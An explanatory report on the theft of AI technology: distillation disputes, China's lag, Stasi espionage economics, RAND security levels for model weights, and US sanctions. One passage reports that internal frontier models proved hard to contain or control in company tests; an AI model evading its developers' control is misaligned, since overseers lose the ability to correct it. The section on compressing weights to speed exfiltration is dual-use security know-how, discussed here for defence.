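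None of this research measures how much theft the investigations prevented. Some scientists may have turned down a Chinese offer or refused to share unpublished work because they feared prosecution, and those decisions would not appear in a database of papers. The White House credits NSPM-33 with making American research more secure, but its strategy gives no figures to support that.

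## How much does theft help the country that steals?

Stolen AI technology probably helps China, but nobody has measured by how much. The best Chinese models are roughly three to seven months behind the best American models on sale, and copying is only one of several reasons the gap is so small. Stealing a model's weights could advance a country by more than that, because the leading American companies have much stronger models than the ones they sell. The best historical measurement comes from East Germany, where industrial espionage raised productivity but displaced some of the country's own research.

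### Two explanations for China's progress

Two witnesses gave Congress different explanations in April 2026. Yusuf Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Donald Trump's agenda. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), he argued that Chinese companies lack the capital, talent and chips to compete directly with American ones, and that they therefore rely more and more on illegitimate methods, often with the Communist Party's support.

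His main evidence is that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones for years. He argued that such a steady gap would arise naturally if companies were learning from a rival's answers, and would be unlikely if they were inventing independently. He called Chinese AI development "largely founded" on distillation, but conceded that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds it up.

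Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, testified six days later. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she accepted that the evidence of distillation is strong and that distillation gives Chinese companies a boost. But she thought it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Distillation supplies data for part of the training process, so it lets a developer speed up or skip some steps but not copy a whole model. She considered several other factors at least as important, including the inventiveness of Chinese scientists.

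Toner's other factors include hacking and insiders, so she did not claim that China's progress is all honest. She and Mahmood disagree mainly about how well Chinese companies would have done without copying, but also about the state's role. Mahmood told Congress that Linwei Ding's thefts from Google were "sparked by an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers". That is hard to reconcile with the judge's later finding that nothing at the trial tied Ding's Chinese colleagues to the government.

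### How far behind China is

In the most recent measurement, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka took the score of each leading open-weight model on a common index and looked up when a proprietary model on public sale had first reached it. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

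The table compares this figure with measurements from the research group Epoch AI, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and *How far behind are open models*, which analyzes 17 benchmarks. Most of these measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the best open-weight models are Chinese.

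| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall score | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight models, overall score | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models, length of task they can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, hacking skills | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by Mahmood | Chinese models since 2023, overall score | 7 months on average |
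| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight models on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| The same analysis | Open-weight models on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The last two rows suggest that the headline figures understate how far behind the followers are. Developers can train on the questions in a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, but not on questions they have never seen. Models that do well on public tests may therefore be less capable in ordinary use than their scores imply.

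Results for hacking vary even more. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes a July 2026 test of Moonshot's previous model by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Yet by October the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a DeepSeek model second in the world for cybersecurity, as Park (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper ETNews. These were different tests of different models, so they do not show exactly how much China caught up, but by autumn the July result was already a poor guide to the hacking ability of Chinese models.

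A larger weakness of all these measurements is that they cover only models the public can use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. China's lag behind the American frontier is therefore probably longer than any figure in the table, unless Chinese companies are holding back equally strong models.

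### Is the steady lag a sign of copying?

A company that distills a rival's model cannot start until that model is available, so it will always be behind by at least the time it takes to collect the model's answers and train on them. Mahmood is right that distillation would produce a lag of a few months, but ordinary competition would too, because a company that is behind can read the leader's papers, hire its former staff and see from its products which ideas work.

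Chinese companies that trail the leaders in AI don't look very different from American ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind. By the same measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Neither Meta nor Amazon is among the companies accused of distilling rivals' models through fake accounts.

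The gap has also been less steady than Mahmood's argument requires. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.2 topped one global ranking for programming tasks. A model trained partly on a rival's answers can overtake that rival only if its developer adds something else.

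Mahmood's claim that China lacks talent conflicts with a 2022 survey he cites as evidence of a security risk. The survey found that about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, which is also evidence that Chinese universities educate many of the world's best AI researchers. Some of these graduates stay in China, and others return with years of American experience.

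China's weakness in computing power is better established. Toner and Mahmood regard access to advanced chips as an American advantage, and Bloomberg Intelligence found that American companies rely on plentiful Nvidia chips while Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency. Some of that efficiency comes from their own inventions. Moonshot developed two components for Kimi K3, called Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, which change how information moves through the model. Together they made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for the earlier K2, according to *Kimi K3 marks a big shift in AI development* (2026).

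A distiller could not have got those components from Claude's answers, because answers do not reveal how a model is built. Moonshot may still have used Claude's answers to train the finished design, as American agencies allege. DeepSeek published work that other companies could use as well. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* calls DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 "a really big deal" because it showed that developers could use reinforcement learning to get a model to reason.

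OpenAI has also reported distillation from Russia, according to Mahmood, but Yandex still used a Chinese company's published weights as the starting point for one of its main models. This is weak evidence because the scale of the Russian activity is unknown, but it fits Toner's view that a country also needs chips, engineers and ideas of its own to gain much from copying.

Toner's explanation is more convincing on the public evidence. A better test may be coming, because American companies are now trying harder to block distillers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that Chinese models could end up nine months behind, citing the crackdown on distillation as one of the pressures. A longer lag would support Mahmood, though chip export controls could also cause it.

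### What each stolen asset is worth

A country that steals a model's weights has a working model at once, and running a single copy takes few chips. Four terabytes of weights would fill the memory of about 29 Nvidia H200 chips, which even a poor state could probably obtain. Serving millions of users would take many thousands of chips, so a chip shortage limits how widely a country can use a stolen model more than whether it can use one at all.

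The advantage from theft does not last long. By Raschka's measure, someone who stole Claude Fable 5.1 on the day of its release would have had a 64-day lead before Moonshot published a model with a similar score that anyone could download. This matters most for Iran, North Korea and Russia, which have no frontier models of their own but can download Chinese ones.

However, a thief can get more from stolen weights than one ageing model. It can train the model further or use it to teach its own next model. It needs no accounts that could be banned, and it can see the reasoning that Anthropic tries to conceal. It can also use the model for AI research, as American companies increasingly do with theirs.

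Unreleased models are more valuable to steal. Outsiders cannot query them, so a rival could not distill them and would have to get the weights, or the methods behind them, through a break-in or an insider. Suppose a company's best internal model is six months ahead of its public one, and China is three months behind the public one. Stealing the internal model's weights would then move China forward by nine months. Axios also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had found such models hard to contain or control in internal tests. A thief would have the same trouble and would know less about how the model was trained.

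Mahmood cites a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, in which insiders said they believed states regularly steal the weights of frontier models. No public evidence confirms this. If it were true, the measured lag would already include the benefit of those thefts, and China would have to be keeping its best stolen models out of its commercial products.

A stolen training method keeps its value until competitors publish or rediscover it. Moonshot says its own inventions made training 2.5 times as efficient. A secret method with the same effect would let 10,000 chips do the training work of 25,000, so methods are especially valuable to a country that is short of chips. Stealing methods also spares the thief failed experiments. According to Mahmood, experiments use most of the computing power at many leading companies.

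Another developer could also use stolen training data straight away, including examples and ratings that experts were paid to produce. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training datasets to leading American AI companies. Toner thought much of it could probably help train advanced models.

Chip designs are the least useful to most thieves, because only a few factories can make the most advanced chips and Taiwan's TSMC runs nearly all of them. A country without such factories would have to adapt the design to older equipment and accept a slower chip. The software that connects thousands of chips, which was among the files Ding took, is easier to adapt to hardware the thief already has.

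### What East Germany gained from spying

The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson made the most careful measurement of what a country gains from industrial espionage. They used a database in which the Stasi, the East German secret police, recorded 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants in the West between 1968 and 1989. Some of the spying filled specific requests. In 1986, for example, the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants later delivered relevant technology.

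Stasi staff had labelled each item with keywords, which Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in an early version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used to match the items to 16 industries. They then compared the flow of stolen information with total factor productivity, the part of an industry's output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. In simplified form, they estimated:

$$\Delta g_{j,t} = \rho\,s_{j,t} + \theta\,p_{j,t} + \eta\,g_{j,t} + \lambda_j + \mu_t + \varepsilon_{j,t}$$

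Here $g_{j,t}$ is the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity in industry $j$ and year $t$, and $\Delta g_{j,t}$ is its change over the next three years. $s_{j,t}$ is the recent inflow of stolen information relative to the industry's output, and $p_{j,t}$ is the gap in patent applications, which stands in for each side's own research. $\lambda_j$ accounts for lasting differences between industries, $\mu_t$ accounts for events that affected every industry in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{j,t}$ is the unexplained remainder.

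The main estimate of $\rho$ was −0.049, and a negative value means that espionage narrowed the gap. An increase of one standard deviation in stolen information, a typical difference between observations, reduced the log gap by 6.9 percentage points.

The Stasi might have sent spies to industries where the productivity gap with West Germany was about to change anyway. To check, Glitz and Meyersson used only the variation in information that they could predict from informants already in place in 1970, and then only the variation caused by informants who stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects. They also tested whether the information appeared to help 18 other developed countries that had not received it, and found no general pattern.

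*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) concluded that without espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. An early version of the paper implies that East German productivity was about 35 per cent of the West German level. If so, it would have been about 30 per cent without espionage. The early version put the effect at only about 6 per cent, so the result depends considerably on the method.

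Most of the benefit came from a small number of very valuable items. In the early version, Stasi evaluators gave their top rating to only 2.8 per cent of the items they assessed. Espionage helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level, probably because its engineers could make better use of what they received. Computers and electronics were the Stasi's main target, but East Germany still fell further behind in them. By 1989, West German productivity in that sector was 416 per cent higher than East Germany's, and it would have been 562 per cent higher without the spying.

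East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Glitz and Meyersson concluded that espionage had partly replaced the country's own research. Espionage was still cheap compared with its benefit, which they valued at about 7.3 billion West German marks in 1988. The foreign intelligence service's operating budget in the late 1980s was about 31 million marks, counting East and West German marks together.

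Other communist countries may have gained less. The Soviet Union had trouble using what it stole, and its acquisitions often led to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How does industrial espionage affect economic growth* (2017).

Two of the East German findings probably apply to AI. First, China has the most to gain because its companies are close to the frontier and can use what is stolen, while Iran and North Korea would gain less from the same files. Second, the number of stolen documents or copied answers is a poor guide to their value, since one good idea can be worth more than thousands of routine pages.

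The size of the effect in East Germany does not apply to Chinese theft of AI. East Germany had little lawful access to Western technology, whereas Chinese companies can read American papers, hire people with American experience and download open-weight models, so theft adds less to what they already know. Glitz and Meyersson also measured changes over three years, and an AI model is obsolete by then. On the other hand, a thief could steal a model's weights, which are a finished product that anyone who has them can copy at almost no cost. Stasi informants could not send home anything like that.

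There is little sign so far that copying has displaced research at Chinese AI companies. Moonshot and DeepSeek, both accused of distillation, have continued to publish new methods. Unlike East Germany's state enterprises, they face fierce competition, and a company that only copied would fall behind its Chinese rivals.

### Why the estimates of American losses are little use for AI

American politicians often quote far larger sums for what the United States loses to intellectual-property theft. The best-known figure comes from the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private panel that in 2017 put the cost at $225 billion to $600 billion a year. That estimate included counterfeit goods and pirated software, but stolen trade secrets made up at least four-fifths of it.

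The commission assumed that trade-secret theft costs between 1 and 3 per cent of the country's economic output, rather than adding up known thefts. It took that range from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PwC and the non-profit CREATe.org, which drew on research spending and estimates of other hidden activities, such as corruption and tax evasion. The method would give the same total whether or not the stolen secrets involved AI. An FBI figure from 2013, which Glitz and Meyersson cite as at the lower end of the range of estimates, was only $19 billion.

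A 2018 report put the European Union's losses from cyber theft at up to €60 billion in growth and 289,000 jobs. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that the report relied heavily on the early version of Glitz and Meyersson's East German study. But Glitz and Meyersson measured what East Germany gained. They found no significant effect on West German productivity, which they thought was because companies in the two countries rarely competed for the same customers. American and Chinese AI companies do compete, so the American victims may well lose more than West Germany did, but the East German figures cannot show how much.

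Even with a complete list of AI thefts, it would be hard to calculate the losses in money. A company's loss depends on how many customers it loses and how many months its lead shrinks, and none of these estimates measures either. The cost of training the stolen model doesn't measure the loss, because the company still has the model.

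## What would keep a model's weights out of a state's hands?

A company can make stealing its model weights slow, conspicuous and very hard for one person to do alone. Stopping the most capable states is much harder, and no AI developer has publicly shown that it can. In a 2024 RAND study, Sella Nevo and colleagues set out the security scale that companies and standards bodies now use, and judged that stopping those states was impossible at the time. Two years later RAND published a design that it thinks could stop them with existing technology, but only in specially built data centres that run finished models.

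### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in, and asked the experts how likely each was to work against an ordinary technology company. They then sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined a security level for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

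| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Resources for one operation | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls, two-step login, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, outside security tests |
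| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | A few central copies, software that hinders copying, two-person approval |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers such as intercepting communications | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use |
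| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Completely isolated networks or hardware that cannot release the weights, armed guards |

Whether SL4 is enough or SL5 is needed depends on how badly a state wants the weights. RAND estimated that the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A single top-priority operation could cost more than North Korea spends on all its hacking in a year, which RAND put at $400 million to $800 million, citing a 2015 press report. SL5 is therefore mainly a defence against China and perhaps Russia, while SL4 might be enough against most of what Iran and North Korea could attempt.

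The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but not on the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. The levels give companies and governments a common vocabulary, but they rest on expert judgement, and nobody has tested whether a data centre with all the SL5 measures would stop a state.

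RAND concluded that nobody could protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states, and that developing the missing defences might take about five years. Companies would probably need help from their country's national security agencies.

### The work on SL5 since 2025

Nevo proposed a national effort to reach the top level, SL5, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025). A cross-industry group, the SL5 Task Force, was already working on it. One of the group's leaders said in a May 2025 talk, *Security*, that about 40 people were taking part and wanted American AI companies to have the option of SL5 within three years. The group has since grown to more than 50 people, including decision-makers from AI companies, chip suppliers and data centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

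Three years is a short time because companies have to plan buildings and custom hardware long before they need them. The think tank IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that operators are building at an unprecedented rate. If a company leaves shielding, separate rooms or one-way network links out of a new data centre, adding them later may be very expensive.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes an SL5 facility that companies or governments could build now. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them to the outside with data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. It also uses formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component behaves as intended.

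This contradicts the 2024 judgement less than it seems to. The earlier study covered models that companies train, study and sell over the internet, and it warned against relying on off-the-shelf products. The new design is for running trained models, and RAND recommends it for national security and emergency response. Training and research would still need protection elsewhere, and a company could not simply move a chatbot with millions of users into such a building. An unreleased model is easier to isolate because it has no customers, but a company that uses it for its own research must still give many employees access.

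Official standards are at an earlier stage. The programme for a July workshop held by the US standards agency, NIST (2026), included a proposed SL5 standard from the task force and an SL3 standard from RAND. Two years after RAND published its scale, standards for even the middle level were still being proposed. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft that draws on experience with supercomputers, was open for comment until 25 September. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, argues in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) that data centres for training frontier models need their own threat model, which includes both states and sophisticated insiders.

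### Making the weights hard to copy

In 2024 RAND thought that AI companies had not yet fully adopted most of the urgent measures but could do so within about a year. The simplest is to keep few copies of the weights in few places. The weights are only as safe as their least protected copy, and RAND's experts gave a state operation a better than 80 per cent chance of exploiting such a copy at an ordinary technology company. At SL3 a company stores the weights in a small number of central locations, and employees cannot make extra copies for convenience. An intruder then cannot find a forgotten copy on a researcher's server. Limiting copies is harder with a popular product, which may run in many data centres, some of them owned by other companies.

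Most employees who work with a model don't need to read its weights. A company can give them software that runs the model, or trains it further, without letting them copy the weights. RAND suggested that at most 50 people should have unrestricted access to the weights, on computers with no outside connection, and that at most 20 should be able to make full copies. Limits like these stop most insiders, as well as hackers who have stolen an ordinary employee's password. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

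A foreign service could still bribe or blackmail one of the people who remain. Two-person approval stops that person from acting alone, because a second employee must agree before anyone copies the weights or changes the code that guards them. At SL4, a change to that code must also wait at least 24 hours. Without the delay, an intruder who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight. Two-person approval does not stop two accomplices, and it fails if the second person approves requests without reading them.

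Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the server can read them then. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by keeping the key in a sealed part of the chip that runs only code the AI company has approved. The server's administrators, the cloud company that owns it and a hacker who controls its operating system would see only encrypted data.

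RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, although the versions for AI chips in 2024 did not protect against someone who could physically tamper with the chip. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank possible improvements, and confidential computing came fourth in importance. Three of the paper's authors work for the security firm Irregular, which could profit from some of the recommendations. The paper's disclosure mentions testing, auditing and security standards rather than hardware, so their employment is a weaker reason to doubt confidential computing's ranking.

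A more ambitious idea is a tamper-proof device that can run or fine-tune a model but has no way of releasing the weights. It would stop even an administrator who knew every password from taking them. Organisations that vouch for websites' identities already protect their most valuable encryption keys in a similar way. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device for AI. One reason is that a large model runs on many chips that must constantly exchange data. Gekker and colleagues still list it eighth among the things to develop. The device would not prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

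### Making the weights slow to remove

Limiting how much data can leave a company's servers slows the theft of a model's weights because the file is so large. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up 1 terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits a second, similar to home broadband, takes about 22 hours. If the company lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave its servers, copying takes 100 days.

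The delay matters because every extra day gives the company another chance to notice. If it has a probability $p$ of detecting the transfer on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing a transfer that lasts $T$ days is:

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-p)^T$$

If a theft has a 2 per cent chance of being detected each day, one that takes a day succeeds 98 per cent of the time, and one that takes 100 days succeeds about 13 per cent of the time. Real detection is less regular, because an alarm that misses a slow transfer on the first day may keep missing it.

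A popular service has to send out far more than 10 gigabytes a day. Ten pages of text take up about 30 kilobytes, so sending that much to each of 100 million users would take about 3 terabytes a day, three times the size of the example model. A thief could try to hide the weights in that traffic, so the company also has to check that only answers leave its servers. For SL4, RAND suggested that no more than 5 per cent of the weights' size should leave each protected site in a year. Stealing the example model would then take 20 years, but the site could send ten pages a day to only about 4,600 people.

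Companies can easily set such limits too loosely. RAND's example for SL3 was to cap outgoing data at 1 per cent of the weights' size a year, but it also suggested that up to 50 researchers could each take out a gigabyte a month. Together, those researchers could remove 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent of a 1-terabyte model.

The arithmetic also assumes that a thief has to take the whole file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) found that a thief could shrink the weights far more than companies do for everyday use, because further training could later repair much of the damage. The paper estimated that this could cut the time needed for a theft from months to days. If the file in the example were ten times smaller, the 100 days would become ten. RAND had already advised companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at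 least ten times smaller than the file.

The experiments used small open-weight models, so it is uncertain how well a frontier model would survive the same compression, though some measurements suggest that larger models compress better. The study also assumes that the thief is already inside the server and can read unencrypted weights. Its finding is a good reason to set stricter limits, but it is not evidence that a well-guarded model would be easy to steal.

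Brown and colleagues examined three defences:

- A developer can train the model so that its weights are harder to compress.
- It can keep changing the stored weights without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces copied on different days don't fit together.
- It can hide a forensic watermark in the weights, which would later identify a stolen copy.

They considered the watermark the most promising because it is cheap and reasonably hard to remove. But it helps only after the theft, and only if the owner can examine the copy. It might deter a company that wanted to sell a product based on stolen weights, but it would do little to deter an intelligence service that kept the model on its own computers.

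### Checking the people

Technical controls depend on the reliability of the people who run them. RAND's experts estimated that the most capable states would have a better than 80 per cent chance of placing their own candidate in an ordinary technology company, and that a standard state operation would have a 40 to 60 per cent chance. North Korea's false hires suggest that the lower estimate may be too low, at least for remote jobs, though few of those jobs would have brought the hires close to a model's weights.

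Hiring checks work best against invented identities. An employer can inspect a new employee's documents in person, hand over the laptop at an office, and check that the person who starts work is the person who was interviewed. These steps would disrupt the North Korean scheme, but they would not stop a foreign intelligence service from recruiting a real engineer with an honest record two years after the engineer was hired.

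RAND recommended ongoing checks on everyone with access to the weights. At SL3, a company screens them every six months. At SL4, it adopts something like the US programme for people who work with nuclear weapons, which monitors their reliability for as long as they hold the job. Companies cannot search intelligence files themselves, so thorough vetting would require government help.

Colleagues may notice a problem before a formal check finds it. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40 per cent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Simple comparisons of records can also help. Someone scanned Linwei Ding's badge at Google's office while he was in China, and automatically comparing badge records with the location of his logins could have raised an alarm.

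A company that screened staff by nationality would mostly flag innocent people and lose valuable employees, since many leading AI researchers in the United States studied in China. Checking for unusual file access or undisclosed outside jobs, such as Ding's, is fairer and more informative.

### What the companies have promised

The leading developers' published commitments stop short of SL5. They also differ in how clearly they identify the attackers they exclude.

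| Company | Published commitment | Attackers it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its ASL-3 security standard, first applied in May 2025 | State programmes that specifically target the company, and insiders with access to systems that handle the weights |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, in its 2025 framework | At SL2, insiders, crime syndicates and states; at SL4, states' top-priority operations |
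| OpenAI | Security controls for models it rates "High" in capability, in its 2025 framework | None named |

Anthropic introduced its security standard with the model Claude Opus 4 and described more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and early limits on outgoing data. The standard covers attacks by criminals, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. Shortly before the launch, Anthropic narrowed it to exclude sophisticated insiders.

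Anthropic excluded targeted state attacks on the grounds that the model would not greatly increase such a state's ability to do harm. That may be a sound judgement about misuse, but a state could still gain a great deal commercially and strategically from the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. Its stock-market filing in October warned investors about the threat from false job applicants, but that warning did not commit the company to any security measures.

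In its framework, Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale to recommend SL2 for models that could seriously help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The company said its own adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers did the same. A company that adopts them alone may fall behind, and the world gains little if a state can steal a similar model from a competitor with weaker security.

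OpenAI lists the kinds of controls it expects, such as restricted access and several layers of defence, but does not name the attackers they should stop. It promised to halt development of any model with "Critical" capabilities until it had defined adequate safeguards. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved some of its technology to offline computers, introduced fingerprint checks and blocked internet connections that staff had not approved. These measures are useful, but outsiders cannot tell from them which of RAND's levels the company has reached.

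### Why unpublished methods are harder to guard

Weights are easier to defend mainly because they are so large, whereas a training method can be described in a small file. A 100-page description takes up about 300 kilobytes as plain text. At the limit of 10 gigabytes a day, stealing the example model would take 100 days, but sending the description would take less than three seconds. An engineer could also remember the central idea and pass it on without copying any files.

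Methods also exist in many places at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that may be in the code, an internal document and its developers' heads, so locking up the document leaves two other ways to get it. They identified 44 routes to an unpublished method. RAND's study of weights had no equivalent for six of these, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of an employee in conversation and learning the method from a former employee. The experts they consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit several of the routes, because these depend on the victim's mistakes.

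Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, or letting each employee learn only what his work requires. OpenAI has done this for some projects. According to the Financial Times, only staff admitted to the project that produced its o1 model could discuss it in shared offices. Internal AI tools can undermine such a policy. A coding assistant that can search all of a company's code may show an employee the methods of a project he was not meant to know about.

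Strict compartmentalisation slows research because researchers often make progress by hearing about one another's work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include shielded buildings and restrictions on researchers' travel and communications at their highest security levels. They suggest a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its methods only at the second. That would leave the methods exposed to capable states, but many methods lose their value within months as competitors discover them independently. It makes more sense for a company to protect a few recent discoveries strictly than to treat everything its researchers know as secret.

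### What stronger protection would cost

RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes a security team of about 100 people, which a company that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford. Separate data centres, custom hardware and lost business would probably cost much more than the team's salaries. Stolen weights may lose their value quickly, which is a good argument against SL5 for every model on sale. The argument is weaker for unreleased models, which may be far ahead of anything a rival has. A company needs to start building SL5 defences before it has such a model.

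Researchers object to RAND's SL3 rules because many of their tools for finding faults in a model or studying how it works need to read the weights directly, which the rules would forbid outside an isolated network. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with ordinary work, while others thought they would severely harm that work and achieve little. Better software could reduce the conflict between security and research by letting researchers run approved experiments without copying the model, and they could do much of their work on smaller models that need less protection. Even so, SL4 and SL5 would slow some research, and a company facing strong competition has an incentive to delay them.

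Tighter security could also concentrate power. If only 20 people can copy an extremely capable model, they and their superiors control something that nobody else has, and SL5 might bring intelligence agencies into the company as well. Some security measures, such as two-person approval and logs that nobody can edit, also make it harder for a chief executive to take the model secretly, and RAND recommends telling employees how to alert the FBI to a senior official's illegitimate access. But these measures cannot stop a company's leaders from openly deciding to misuse a model they lawfully control, so that task falls to boards, courts and legislators. Weak security would also distribute power unfairly, since it would favor the states with the best hackers.

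Secrecy may also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether models are safe. Independent researchers can learn more from a model's weights than from its answers. At SL4, a company also treats details of its defences as sensitive, so the public cannot check its claims about them. Companies can still admit outside researchers to a secure site, let trusted auditors test the defences, and publish their own findings about a model's dangers without releasing the weights.

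Safety methods are harder to separate from commercial secrets. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research, but it also made language models much more useful to customers. Keeping such a technique secret would deny it to foreign competitors, but also to other developers who could use it to make their models safer.

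## What can governments do, and what have their measures achieved?

In October 2026 the United States imposed its first sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act for the theft of AI secrets, without having to prove that the Chinese government was involved. Most other American proposals are still bills or recommendations, and there is no good evidence that any measure has reduced AI theft. Chinese hacking of companies fell around 2015, which is the nearest thing to a success, but the fall began before the diplomatic pledge that is often credited with causing it.

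### How PAIPA works

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, or PAIPA, became law on 5 January 2023. It requires the president to send Congress a yearly report naming foreigners connected to significant thefts of American trade secrets. Under the text in the U.S. Code, the theft must have happened on or after that date. It must also have contributed to a significant threat to the country's security, foreign policy or economy, or be likely to cause one. The president can name:

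- people and organisations that knowingly took part in the theft or benefited from it;
- anyone who gave the theft significant support;
- organisations that a thief, beneficiary or supporter owns, controls or uses as an agent;
- the chief executives and directors of companies that stole, benefited or gave support.

The president must impose at least five of twelve possible penalties on a listed organisation. These include freezing its American property, blocking its bank transfers, banning Americans from investing in it, and restricting exports to it. A listed individual automatically faces a property freeze and a visa ban. The president can waive the penalties in the national interest, and the law expires in January 2030.

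Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wrote the law with Ben Sasse, argued in a statement quoted by LexBlog that the United States had to penalize foreign companies heavily for stealing its technology. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft* adds that lawsuits and prosecutions often fail when the thief is abroad. Sanctions don't require the thief to appear in an American court, but they do little harm to a company with no American property, customers or investors.

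The first report was due in mid-2023, but the first sanctions came only on 24 February 2026 and did not involve AI. The U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) describes how Peter Williams, an Australian working for an American defence contractor, stole eight secret methods of exploiting software flaws and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker, for $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. The department sanctioned the broker, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and his company in the United Arab Emirates.

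Operation Zero publicly offers its products to the Russian government, among other customers, but the department did not say Moscow had received these. The Treasury sanctioned the same three targets that day under an older order against hackers, so PAIPA probably added little to their punishment.

### The sanctions on Linwei Ding's network

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese organisations connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. The table combines the grounds for the sanctions, as reported in IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), with PAIPA's requirements.

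| Organisation | Role | Ground for listing | Does the law require knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Zhisuan Technology | Ding's company | Taking part in the theft or benefiting from it | Yes, but it is enough that the company should have known |
| MiraclePlus (Qiji Chuangtan Beijing Investment Management) | Incubator that gave Zhisuan money for a stake | Supporting the theft | No |
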